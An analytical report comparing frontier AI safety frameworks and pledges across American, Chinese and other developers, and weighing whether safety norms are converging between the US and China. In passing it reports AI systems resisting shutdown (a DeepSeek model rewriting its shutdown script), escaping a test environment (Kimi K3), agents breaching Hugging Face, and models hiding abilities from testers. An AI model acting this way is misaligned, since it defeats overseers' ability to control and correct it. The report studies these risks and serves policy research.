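OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself, with a High and a Critical threshold for each. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI deploys a model at High, and requires them during development if the model reaches Critical. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time, because Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

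But OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. No replacement appears to have come out by early December.

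Google DeepMind has mostly added to its framework. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes a new threshold for models that could manipulate people's beliefs in high-stakes settings. Before any external launch of a model that has reached a threshold, the company reviews a safety case, a detailed argument that the risks have been reduced to a manageable level. It also reviews large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. In April 2026 it added lower "tracked" levels in some areas to catch less extreme risks sooner.

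### Coding eight documents

The table uses METR's nine elements. "Yes" means the text commits the developer to the element or, if an institute or state body wrote it, recommends the element. "Part" means the text covers only some cases or falls short of METR's definition. A document that its author regularly reissues counts as "Yes" for updating. Where METR has coded the same version of a document, the table follows METR except in one cell for G42.

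| Element | Anthropic 3.4 | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | G42 | Naver 2024 | Chinese AI Safety Commitments | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | TC260 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Part | Yes | Part |
| Security of weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Part | Part | Part |
| Deployment safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes |
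| Halt to deployment | Part | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Halt to development | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Drawing out full abilities | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Part | Part |
| Timing of tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Part |
| Accountability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Part |
| Updating | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes |

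Anthropic gets "Part" for both halts because of the conditions about competitors. It also gets "Part" for drawing out a model's abilities because it now promises only "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk, whereas the 2024 version of its framework promised to match the effort it expected from attackers.

G42's only "Part" is for its ambiguous promise to restrict deployment, which METR counts as a commitment to halt it. Naver gets a "Yes" for halting deployment because its 2024 matrix includes an instruction to withhold some systems. If version 2.0 has replaced that text, this rating becomes "No" and Naver's rating for the timing of tests drops to "Part".

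The Chinese AI Safety Commitments get their only "Yes" because they require red-team tests before each release or update. Their self-defined "risk baselines" count as partial thresholds, and their infrastructure clause would protect model weights only indirectly.

The Shanghai framework scores well because it is modelled on company frameworks and its red zone covers both kinds of halt. It calls for testing what a model can do without added safeguards, which is close to drawing out the model's full abilities. It gives an order of work more than a timetable. TC260's five risk grades count as partial thresholds because none of them depends on a specific dangerous ability. TC260 also lists weight theft and models that hide their abilities from testers as risks, so it gets "Part" in both of those rows.

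These results match METR's for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Naver. METR's three extra marks for Anthropic reflect the 2025 policy, which was still in force when METR published. Singer's comparison of the Chinese pledge with the Seoul text supports the pledge's two "No" marks for halts.

Other reviewers are more critical of the American developers. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, calls OpenAI's 2025 text clearer than its predecessor but a weak commitment, because OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work. The Future of Life Institute and Stelling and colleagues, who judged the quality of provisions as well as their presence, also found gaps in the American texts. Like METR, both assessed only companies, so the columns for the Shanghai framework and TC260 lack a comparable outside check.

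### A model that helps novices make a known biological agent

Suppose a developer plans to launch a general-purpose model in three weeks. Its testers recruit 90 people with basic biology training and ask each to plan how to make a known dangerous biological agent. Thirty use internet search, 30 use the best chatbot already on the market, and 30 use the new model. Experts judge that two of the plans made with internet search would work, compared with eight made with the existing chatbot and 12 made with the new model.

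The developer first has to choose a baseline. The new model raises the success rate by 33 percentage points over search but by only 13 over the existing chatbot. In a trial this small, the 13-point gap is about 1.1 standard errors and could easily be chance, while the 33-point gap is more than three standard errors. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so it would use a figure close to 33 points. Amazon's threshold concerns help beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". A manager who wanted to launch could argue that the existing chatbot is such a tool. Each new model would then raise the baseline for the next one and make it look safer.

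Google DeepMind's threshold concerns additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. A success rate alone is not enough to apply it. Reviewers would have to estimate something like the number of attempts a year, the increase in the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the deaths from a successful attempt, then multiply the three. As an invented example, one attempt every five years, a one-percentage-point increase in real-world success and 50,000 deaths give 0.2 × 0.01 × 50,000, or 100 additional expected deaths a year. With one attempt every 50 years, the result falls to ten. Real reviewers would also have to guess at their inputs.

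Assume that the developer settles on search as the baseline and treats the model as dangerous. The table shows what follows under each document.

| Document | Next step | Who decides | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 3.4 | Apply filters, vetted access and security at least as strong as its present "ASL-3" protections | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A redacted Risk Report every three to six months, with an earlier analysis for a significantly more capable public model |
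| OpenAI | Withhold the model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Often a safety report at launch |
| Google DeepMind | Review a safety case before external launch | A corporate governance body | Often a safety report at launch |
| G42 | Add safeguards; restrict deployment or pause development if they fall short | Internal committees | A yearly transparency report, so far without results for named models |
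| Naver 2024 | Withhold the model until additional safeguards are in place | Internal teams, and the board's risk committee since 2026 | General reports on safety work |
| Chinese AI Safety Commitments | Manage the risk as the company thinks fit | The company, which must name a safety leader | A description of potential risks in the documentation |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Control deployment in the yellow zone, or suspend it in the red | The developer | Whatever the developer publishes |
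| TC260 3.0 | Match safeguards to the product's risk grade | The company, subject to any sector rules | Nothing specific to the model |

The documents differ most in what they require when safeguards fail. If testers found a way past a model's filters a week before launch, OpenAI could not launch under its current framework until it had fixed the problem, unless it used its exception for competitors. Google DeepMind would need new evidence for its safety case. A signatory of the Chinese pledge could launch without violating it.

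Anthropic's policy leaves the decision open. Knowledge of dangerous biology alone doesn't make a model "highly capable" in the policy's sense, so Anthropic's two promises to delay don't automatically apply. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could judge the remaining risk acceptable. If their case relied heavily on other companies' models posing similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission, would also have to approve. For this threshold, Anthropic recommends having a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe. It says it expects to keep meeting that recommendation but doesn't guarantee it.

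A recent stock-market filing by Anthropic complicates this reading. In the filing, dated 10 November and quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic says it has met its threshold for automated AI research, judging by the models it expects to build. The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Since the promises to delay also cover a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", they may now be closer to taking effect, though they would still depend on what its competitors were doing.

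Unlike the other three American texts, xAI's framework sets a number for how well filters must work in this case. The company will deploy a model only if it answers fewer than one in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions on an internal test. A model that answered nine of 200 would pass, but it would still answer a persistent user about once in 22 attempts if each attempt had the same chance. The number is still useful because outsiders could hold xAI to it if they had access to the test.

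### Who is bound, and whether practice matches the text

A "Yes" in the Shanghai column binds nobody, while a "Yes" in G42's column is the company's public promise about its own conduct. TC260's guidance falls between the two, since regulators may use it to judge companies that never agreed to it. The American developers' promises began as voluntary, and Anthropic (2026) still calls its policy a voluntary framework, but California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Expert-level help with a biological weapon is one of the listed causes, so the hypothetical model could well fall under the law.

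Companies can meet these duties in separate documents. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* for California and the European Union, while keeping its older framework as the foundation. The new document has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a tracked category in the older one. Anthropic also deals with legal requirements separately, so its weaker voluntary promise doesn't necessarily weaken its legal duties. Comparing only the voluntary texts may therefore understate what American developers must do.

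Developers can also do more than their frameworks require. Anthropic set a non-binding goal of building an internal system that could find ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as the participants in its public reward scheme. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after a comparison with reward schemes that ran from April to September. Anthropic judged its own success, but it had published the test in advance.

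Anthropic has also let outsiders examine its reasoning. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out the claims behind its safety argument and how they could be wrong. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and other internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

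Readers can't fully check that conclusion, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, accepted that the heavy redactions made METR's work harder to verify, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that full details would show competitors how to go faster. That may be true, but withholding them also protects commercial secrets, as he acknowledged.

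OpenAI has nine "Yes" marks and has had a more troubled year. The Financial Times reported that it had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The framework's text did not change that month, so a coder working from documents would not have detected a change in either case. The company has also put more resources into safety since the Hugging Face breach, including about 20% extra computing power for new monitoring.

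Among non-Western developers, G42 has eight "Yes" marks but has published no results for a named model of its own. Zhipu has no framework that could be coded, but it still delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. METR could question Anthropic's judgement because Anthropic had published a threshold and shared the evidence. A reviewer with the same access to Zhipu's data would have no published threshold to compare it with.

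## Why developers outside the West adopt these commitments

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page policy that sets conditions for releasing the weights of its most capable models, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, while Zhipu signed them on the first day but still has not published a framework. Any explanation of why developers make safety promises has to account for both companies, and for why most of China's leading developers did not sign the Seoul commitments but signed a similar domestic pledge seven months later.

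There are six main explanations. They overlap, but each leads to different expectations about who signs and what they do afterwards.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Summit hosts invite and press companies | Companies sign at summits, most readily when their own government is the host |
| Companies want foreign customers, chips and capital | Those with most to gain abroad sign foreign texts and keep to them |
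| Companies anticipate regulation at home | They sign texts backed by their own officials, and change their models when rules approach |
| Governments use companies for diplomacy | Signatures follow foreign policy, and governments prefer texts with a national brand |
| Researchers inside companies share the concern | Companies with close ties to safety researchers go first and do more than they promised |
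| Signing is a cheap way to look responsible | Companies sign anything without a penalty, then change little |

### Invitations from summit hosts

The signing dates fit the first row well, since all seven non-Western signatories joined either on the opening day of the Seoul summit or three days before the Paris summit. Developers also tend to take part in the initiatives their own governments sponsor. South Korean companies signed at Seoul, Japanese companies answer the Hiroshima questionnaire, and Indian companies joined the New Delhi commitments.

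But South Korea's influence as host had limits, even over its own companies. On the second day of the summit, the science minister, Lee Jong-ho, announced the less demanding Seoul AI Business Pledge with Naver, Kakao, SK Telecom, KT, LG AI Research and Samsung, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Commitment to Responsible AI Development*. *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements* lists 14 signatories to the pledge, six of which had not accepted the commitments on risk thresholds. Four of those six were South Korean, though it is unclear whether anyone had asked them to accept thresholds.

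Singer reports that the organisers approached Chinese companies before the summit, once they realised how much weaker the commitments would be without developers from the world's second AI power. Only Zhipu signed. Singer doesn't name the companies approached or explain why the others didn't sign. They may have refused, run out of time, or waited for a signal from Beijing that never came. Whatever their reasons, an invitation from a foreign government was not enough.

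### Customers, chips and capital

G42 is the strongest evidence for the commercial explanation. It signed the commitments a month after Microsoft announced its investment, and it published its framework on time. The Technology Innovation Institute, which is in the same city and signed at the same summit, had no comparable American investor and published no framework. This is only one pair of organisations, and G42 also had METR's help, so the comparison can't settle whether the investment made the difference.

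Chinese developers care about foreign opinion. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* describes a 2026 visit by a group of American and British writers to DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and others. An anonymous source who had met the group told a Beijing newspaper that the visit was a chance to make Chinese models better known abroad, and hoped that companies like Apple and Walmart would then adopt them.

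Alibaba's Qwen models are widely used abroad, so if foreign customers were the main reason to sign, Alibaba should have been among the first. It may have gained some goodwill indirectly, since The Hindu named it among Zhipu's backers when Zhipu signed, but that is a guess about motives, and Alibaba itself took on no obligations.

Safety work has not given Chinese organisations access to American technology. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence belongs to China's AI safety association, which launched in Paris in February 2025. A month later the United States put the academy on its Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign organisations.

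More recent American policy supports the same conclusion. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026), an article in The Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to Beijing, summarises two US announcements of 15 November. In one, the United States and nine partners, including South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, agreed to protect AI supply chains. None of the five proposed working groups is about developers' safety frameworks, though one covers AI security and resilience. The other was a rule to stop companies headquartered in China from using advanced American chips in third countries, which a Chinese developer can't escape by publishing a framework.

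### Regulation at home

The domestic pledge came from CAICT, whose earlier drafts had fed into binding rules, so companies had a reason to sign it that they did not have for any foreign text. They also knew what officials wanted. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) found that ten of the 17 signatories had contributed to the national standard for chatbots, which was being prepared before they signed. It concludes that the pledge mainly reflects the Party's idea of safety, which puts political security first. This conclusion goes too far, because the pledge also covers safety teams, penetration tests and research. But it helps explain why signing was easy, since the companies already had to do much of what they were promising.

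Something similar happened with AI agents. In November 2026 CAICT and 19 other organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, launched a "self-discipline convention" with eight measures, ranging from security defences to wider use of agents in industry, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). China was already drafting its mandatory standard on agent safety, so this time the companies signed knowing that a rule was coming.

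State rules can also discourage voluntary safety work. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Matt Sheehan says Chinese developers have so many compliance duties that they don't add voluntary tests for severe risks, while American developers had few duties and put their effort into voluntary testing. Zhipu warned investors in its prospectus about the burden of complying with half a dozen or more AI regulations, according to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*.

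The best evidence that developers change their behaviour before rules take effect comes from October and November 2026. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that within weeks of China proposing its export ban on certain attack tools, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had released models with weaker offensive cyber skills. Alibaba also withheld the weights of its latest flagship model.

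The order of events is suggestive, but it can't fully explain why developers adopted these commitments. Moonshot must have chosen its training data before the draft appeared, and Zhipu had delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. Officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu by early July, so some companies may have had private warning. Earlier in the year, though, the visitors found an industry that seemed to be moving fast until officials gave it "a tap on the shoulder".

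### Diplomacy through companies

Singer describes China's habit of launching its own initiative shortly before joining an international one. China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the declaration at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in 2023. He argues that a policy idea lasts longer in China if officials can trace it to Chinese origins. The domestic pledge would then be a way to make the Seoul ideas acceptable in China.

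Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments in Paris. MiniMax and 01.AI did, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent did not. The Chinese government sent its new safety association to Paris instead. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, judge that it backed the association mainly because it wanted a part in global discussions. The association's website was only in English, and its English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name puts development first.

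Beijing also has reasons to keep its companies out of safety commitments written abroad. In September 2026 its foreign ministry said that "no single country or enterprise" could solve the problem and that the United Nations should lead (ETV Bharat, *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings*, 2026). An analyst at the research firm Omdia said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies (The News International, *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?*, 2026). *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), published in the state-run Global Times, attributes the executives' calls to a wish to keep market dominance.

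These statements concern a slowdown, which is a much bigger request than publishing a framework, and they came two years after Seoul. Three Chinese companies signed the Seoul text without any visible penalty, so Beijing evidently tolerated it. It is unknown whether officials discouraged other Chinese companies from signing.

### Staff who share the concern

Personal conviction could explain why Zhipu went first. Its founders came from Tsinghua University, which Singer and colleagues identify as the centre of the Chinese network of people who worry about catastrophic risk. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie has said AI systems able to improve themselves will require international cooperation to guarantee safety "for all the world". Zhipu's lack of a framework is harder to explain given these views, because a company with such founders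 should have been among the most likely to write one.

Other staff gave less idealistic accounts. Technicians at Moonshot told the visitors that AI safety research was "overrated" and that a company so short of computing power had little need to study superintelligence. At another company, a developer said the main difficulty was stopping its agent from hacking websites. The team had written its own internal safety framework, drawing partly on METR's work, months before the Cyberspace Administration issued its guidance on agents. Because an agent that attacks websites is a bad product, the team had reason to act even without believing in catastrophic risks. Lingua Sinica warns that the visitors' hosts were trying to make a good impression and may not represent their companies.

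Views have shifted in at least one company. In November 2026 Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, who used to work at OpenAI, said that models' cyber skills, and soon their biological ones, would reach a point where "it's actually possible to do harm". Tencent reduced the cyber skills of its Hy4 model before releasing it that month. It also published an 81-page system card with external tests for severe risks, which Thorbecke calls a first for a major Chinese developer.

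Senior researchers are divided. Gao Wen, who sits on a national AI advisory committee, responded to American calls for a slowdown by saying that "Development is paramount", according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. But he would accept restrictions on systems that can rewrite their own goals. Concerned researchers may have more effect by writing rules than by persuading employers. Sheehan notes that Zhou Bowen, the head of Shanghai AI Laboratory, now leads a standards working group on AI safety.

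### Cheap promises

Research on other industries gives some reason for cynicism. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members of Responsible Care, an American chemical industry code that had no penalties at the time, improved their environmental record more slowly than companies outside it. But *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) found that facilities certified under ISO 14001, an environmental standard that requires outside audits, complied better with clean-air law. The Seoul commitments and the Chinese pledge have neither penalties nor compulsory audits, so they resemble Responsible Care more closely.

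Only two of the seven non-Western signatories published a framework for severe risks by the Paris deadline, and Naver has since issued a second version of its framework that drops the instruction not to deploy. Among Chinese developers, signing the Seoul commitments has been a poor predictor of later steps.

| Developer | Seoul commitments | Domestic pledge | Notable step since |
|---|---|---|---|
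| Zhipu | Signed | Signed | Delayed GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks |
| MiniMax and 01.AI | Signed | Signed | No framework by November 2025 |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | Signed | Published conditions for releasing weights |
| Tencent | Not signed | Signed | Published a system card with outside tests |
| Alibaba | Not signed | Signed | Kept the full version of its latest flagship closed |
| Moonshot | Not signed | Not signed | Reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's cyber skills |

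The steps in the last column all date from August to December 2026, well over a year after the companies signed their pledges. They came as Chinese models became much better at cyberattacks, so rising capability probably prompted them more than the pledges did. Moonshot also gave up some of its model's performance, and Alibaba gave up the publicity of a full open release, which is hard to explain if the companies only wanted to look responsible.

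### The Chinese puzzle

Fourteen of the 17 signatories of the domestic pledge have never accepted the Seoul text, which suggests that they saw some drawback in signing it. They may have objected to the thresholds and the promise to halt, which the domestic pledge omits. They may also have been wary of joining a British and South Korean initiative without their own government's approval. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed both texts, so neither concern was prohibitive, at least for start-ups.

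Unlike the Seoul commitments, the domestic pledge has a ministry's backing and contains no thresholds. Either difference would explain the signatures on its own. Their effects could be separated only if CAICT had offered companies a version with thresholds, or if a foreign host had offered Chinese companies one without them. The commercial explanation is the weakest here, because a Chinese-language pledge that few foreign customers had heard of could do little for sales abroad.

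Shipan and Volden's *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008) uses anti-smoking rules in American cities to distinguish four ways policies spread between governments: learning from others' results, economic competition, imitation and coercion. CAICT announced the Chinese pledge almost seven weeks before the Seoul signatories' frameworks were due, so its drafters had few results to learn from. The phrases it shares with the Seoul commitments look more like imitation, and its omission of their thresholds fits a concern about economic competition. Singer and colleagues argue that foreign safety ideas take hold in China when they complement national interests.

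DeepSeek's new policy shows one way developers could still adopt thresholds. It refers to the red-line categories in the framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, which is modelled on foreign company frameworks. DeepSeek will approve online service and open release separately, and will compare each model with the strongest open and closed models available. If a model is at or beyond the frontier in a risk area, DeepSeek may withhold the weights unless its analysis shows a documented margin of safety, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. DeepSeek wrote that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and "the emerging international discussion".

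Almost every explanation fits this policy. Seven weeks before its publication, Beijing had proposed export controls on the most advanced models. In October the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. About a week before publication, Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters, and in 12% with them. DeepSeek had commissioned an outside assessment, probably this one, of whether V4 Pro could escape human control, which suggests some concern inside the company. The policy's title also refers to "systemic risk", the term European law uses for the dangers of the most capable models, so the policy may have been written partly for foreign regulators.

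The policy's scope helps a little in weighing these explanations. It covers chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as cyberattacks, while the parts of the export proposal on dangerous uses mostly concern cyber tools, so the proposal alone can't explain the policy. It would be stronger evidence if DeepSeek withheld a model under its own rule in an area where no Chinese regulator has asked for restraint.

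## Whether safety norms are converging across political systems

DeepSeek's release policy of December 2026 refers to red lines from a Shanghai framework that was modelled on the frameworks of foreign companies. At least one safety norm has therefore spread from Western developers to a Chinese developer's release rules. It is harder to tell whether other norms are spreading too, because two developers can use the same phrase or name the same risk and still act differently when a model turns out to be dangerous.

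The table separates five layers of convergence. The judgements apply mainly to China and the United States, where the evidence is best.

| Layer | What convergence would mean | How far it has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Officials and developers describe the problem in the same terms | Far, though the terms can carry different meanings |
| Lists of risks | They name the same severe risks | Far between China and the US, less elsewhere |
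| Procedures | They use similar tests, thresholds and rules for stopping | Partly, and mostly for AI agents |
| Observed practice | They act alike when a model looks dangerous | A few cases since August 2026 |
| Enforcement | Someone can hold them to comparable rules | Hardly at all across borders |

### Shared words and shared risks

On 23 September 2026, Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council that the goal was AI that "demonstrably remains under our control". A day later, beside Donald Trump at the White House, Xi Jinping said AI should always be "under human control". *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) treats Xi's line as borrowed from the UN, but Beijing had little need to borrow it, since TC260 had made preventing loss of control a governing principle a year earlier.

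The two men may not have meant the same thing. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that in China human control effectively means control by Communist Party bodies such as the CAC. A model that officials could switch off at any time but no outsider could examine would meet that standard but not Bengio's, because "demonstrably" implies evidence that other people can check.

Another shared term has even less content. Trump calls AI in general "super intelligence", a phrase that researchers reserve for systems far beyond human ability, and he claimed that Xi liked it. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

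In CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, Brian Tse of Concordia AI says Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ over how to frame and rank them. TC260, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the large American developers all now list weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control as risks. TC260's Framework 3.0 also lists foreign supply cut-offs and threats to ideology, which no American company does.

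The Chinese and US governments also each see the other country's models as a danger. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten China's critical information infrastructure. Two months later the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said hackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models. Both men were worried about cyberattacks, but fearing each other's models doesn't give either government a reason to trust the other's tests.

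Outside these two countries, the lists of risks have sometimes diverged. Naver dropped loss of control from its risk categories in 2026, and the companies that signed the New Delhi commitments made no promises in them about weapons.

### How the norms travel

Scientists and company researchers have done much to spread safety norms across political systems. In May 2026 Singapore hosted its second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, which produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). The paper lists more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei, G42, CAICT, and the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes. It lists nobody from DeepSeek, Zhipu or Moonshot.

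The contributors took part as individuals and agreed on what to research. They describe the text as a scientific consensus, not a policy document. On biological and chemical weapons, for example, they want trials that measure how much a model helps an attacker, along with "practical thresholds for unacceptable levels of risk". Seoul signatories had promised two years earlier to set such thresholds. Experts still list them as a research problem, which helps explain why so many companies' thresholds are vague or missing.

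For open-weight models, the contributors recommend testing the worst case before release, including deliberately retraining the model to be harmful. They also call filtering training data the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove. Moonshot used that method for Kimi K3.1 Pro three months after the text came out, though there is no evidence that it got the idea there.

The Singapore text complements the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. The report reviews the scientific evidence on the risks, and the Singapore contributors recommend what researchers should study next. American and Chinese specialists also hold unofficial talks, known as track II dialogues. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman draws on seven years in one such dialogue and discusses the two countries' shared concerns about AI-enabled cyber and biological risks.

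The same few people link these meetings to Chinese rule-making. Zhou Bowen sat on the Singapore steering committee and leads a standards working group on AI safety, and his laboratory co-wrote the Shanghai framework. Tse was also on the committee, and two CAICT researchers contributed. Ideas from Singapore can therefore quickly reach the people who draft Chinese rules. But the agreement may look broader than it is, since people who attend safety conferences are more likely than their employers or governments to share these concerns.

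China is building a separate channel. Xi launched the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 founding members, all from what Chatham House calls the Global South, including Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa, Pakistan and Russia. No major Western democracy joined. Besides access to models, Beijing is offering developing countries some 5,000 training places through other forums such as the African Union and BRICS. Xi also addressed safety in his speech, calling for laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems.

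WAICO could bring safety norms to governments that had no part in the Seoul commitments, but it could also lead them to distrust those norms. Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, warned at the Security Council that measures taken "in the name of safety must not become instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan was plainly objecting to American export controls, but its argument would apply equally to a rule that kept dangerous model weights closed.

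### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. After Trump visited China in May 2026, a commentary from Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation "promising". That September, Bessent met China's vice-premier He Lifeng in New York for what China's commerce ministry described as the first dialogue on AI, apparently meaning the first under Trump. The American side proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

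The week of his summit with Xi, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and on the morning of the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". But by the end of the visit, the two leaders had agreed to hold a regular dialogue and open a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House called the forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

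More talks followed at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November. Beforehand, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Such an exchange would be a step from shared language towards shared procedures. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary of the September agreement had mentioned only risks and benefits.

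On 20 November, after meeting Xi, Trump announced that the two would set up "joint guardrails". He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The announcement was still a marked change from September, when he had called the Department of Justice America's guardrail. Bessent said the same day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. No written statement from the talks contains that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi asked only that AI in general remain under human control.

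Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that China and the United States had confirmed 27 November for the next round of their AI talks. The hardest question for the negotiators is what counts as an incident. In August 2026, according to researchers cited by CNA, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of a UK AI Security Institute test environment. If the test had been American and the model had reached a hospital's network, Moonshot might not have known, since anyone can run the published weights, and China would then have had nothing to report. The Americans would have known, but it isn't clear that they would owe Beijing a warning about a Chinese model on American machines.

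In early October, the state-linked commentary account 玉渊谭天 proposed in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that China and the United States first agree on what makes a risk "major" and which model behaviour counts as serious loss of control. It said they should then settle which events to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens to a side that fails to report. Setting consequences for failing to report would be more demanding than anything either government has announced.

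In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a commentary for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) argues that China and the US should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. I think these pre-release requirements are the right subject for judging convergence, because a hotline is only used after a model has caused trouble.

### Procedures and practice

Safety procedures are most alike for AI agents. The Singapore contributors set out ten principles for managing them, including least privilege (giving an agent only the access it needs), traceable identity, interruptibility and human oversight. The measures in TC260's appendix on agents are much the same. These are ordinary security practices that a bank would want anyway, which is probably why agreement came easily.

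There is less agreement on who checks a developer's work. Anthropic has advocated placing independent monitors inside AI companies. China has proposed nothing similar and relies on duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. Chinese regulators can block a chatbot's launch, which an embedded monitor could not do, but a monitor could see models that never reach the public.

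China and the United States are furthest apart on whether to slow down AI development. When the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI called in September for a more moderate pace of frontier development, a China Daily editorial called it a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. It compared the plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Global Times accused Anthropic of using a "Cold War playbook". Chinese commentators had voiced similar suspicions since at least July, when they said the United States wanted AI talks because it feared losing its lead, according to Asia Times (2026).

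Both newspapers objected mainly to China's exclusion. Global Times argued that excluding China would raise the world's "risks of loss of control", so it acknowledged the risk even though it rejected the proposal. These objections don't show how Beijing would respond to a proposal it had helped write. They may be convenient, though, since a government that doesn't want to slow down can always object to who drafted the plan.

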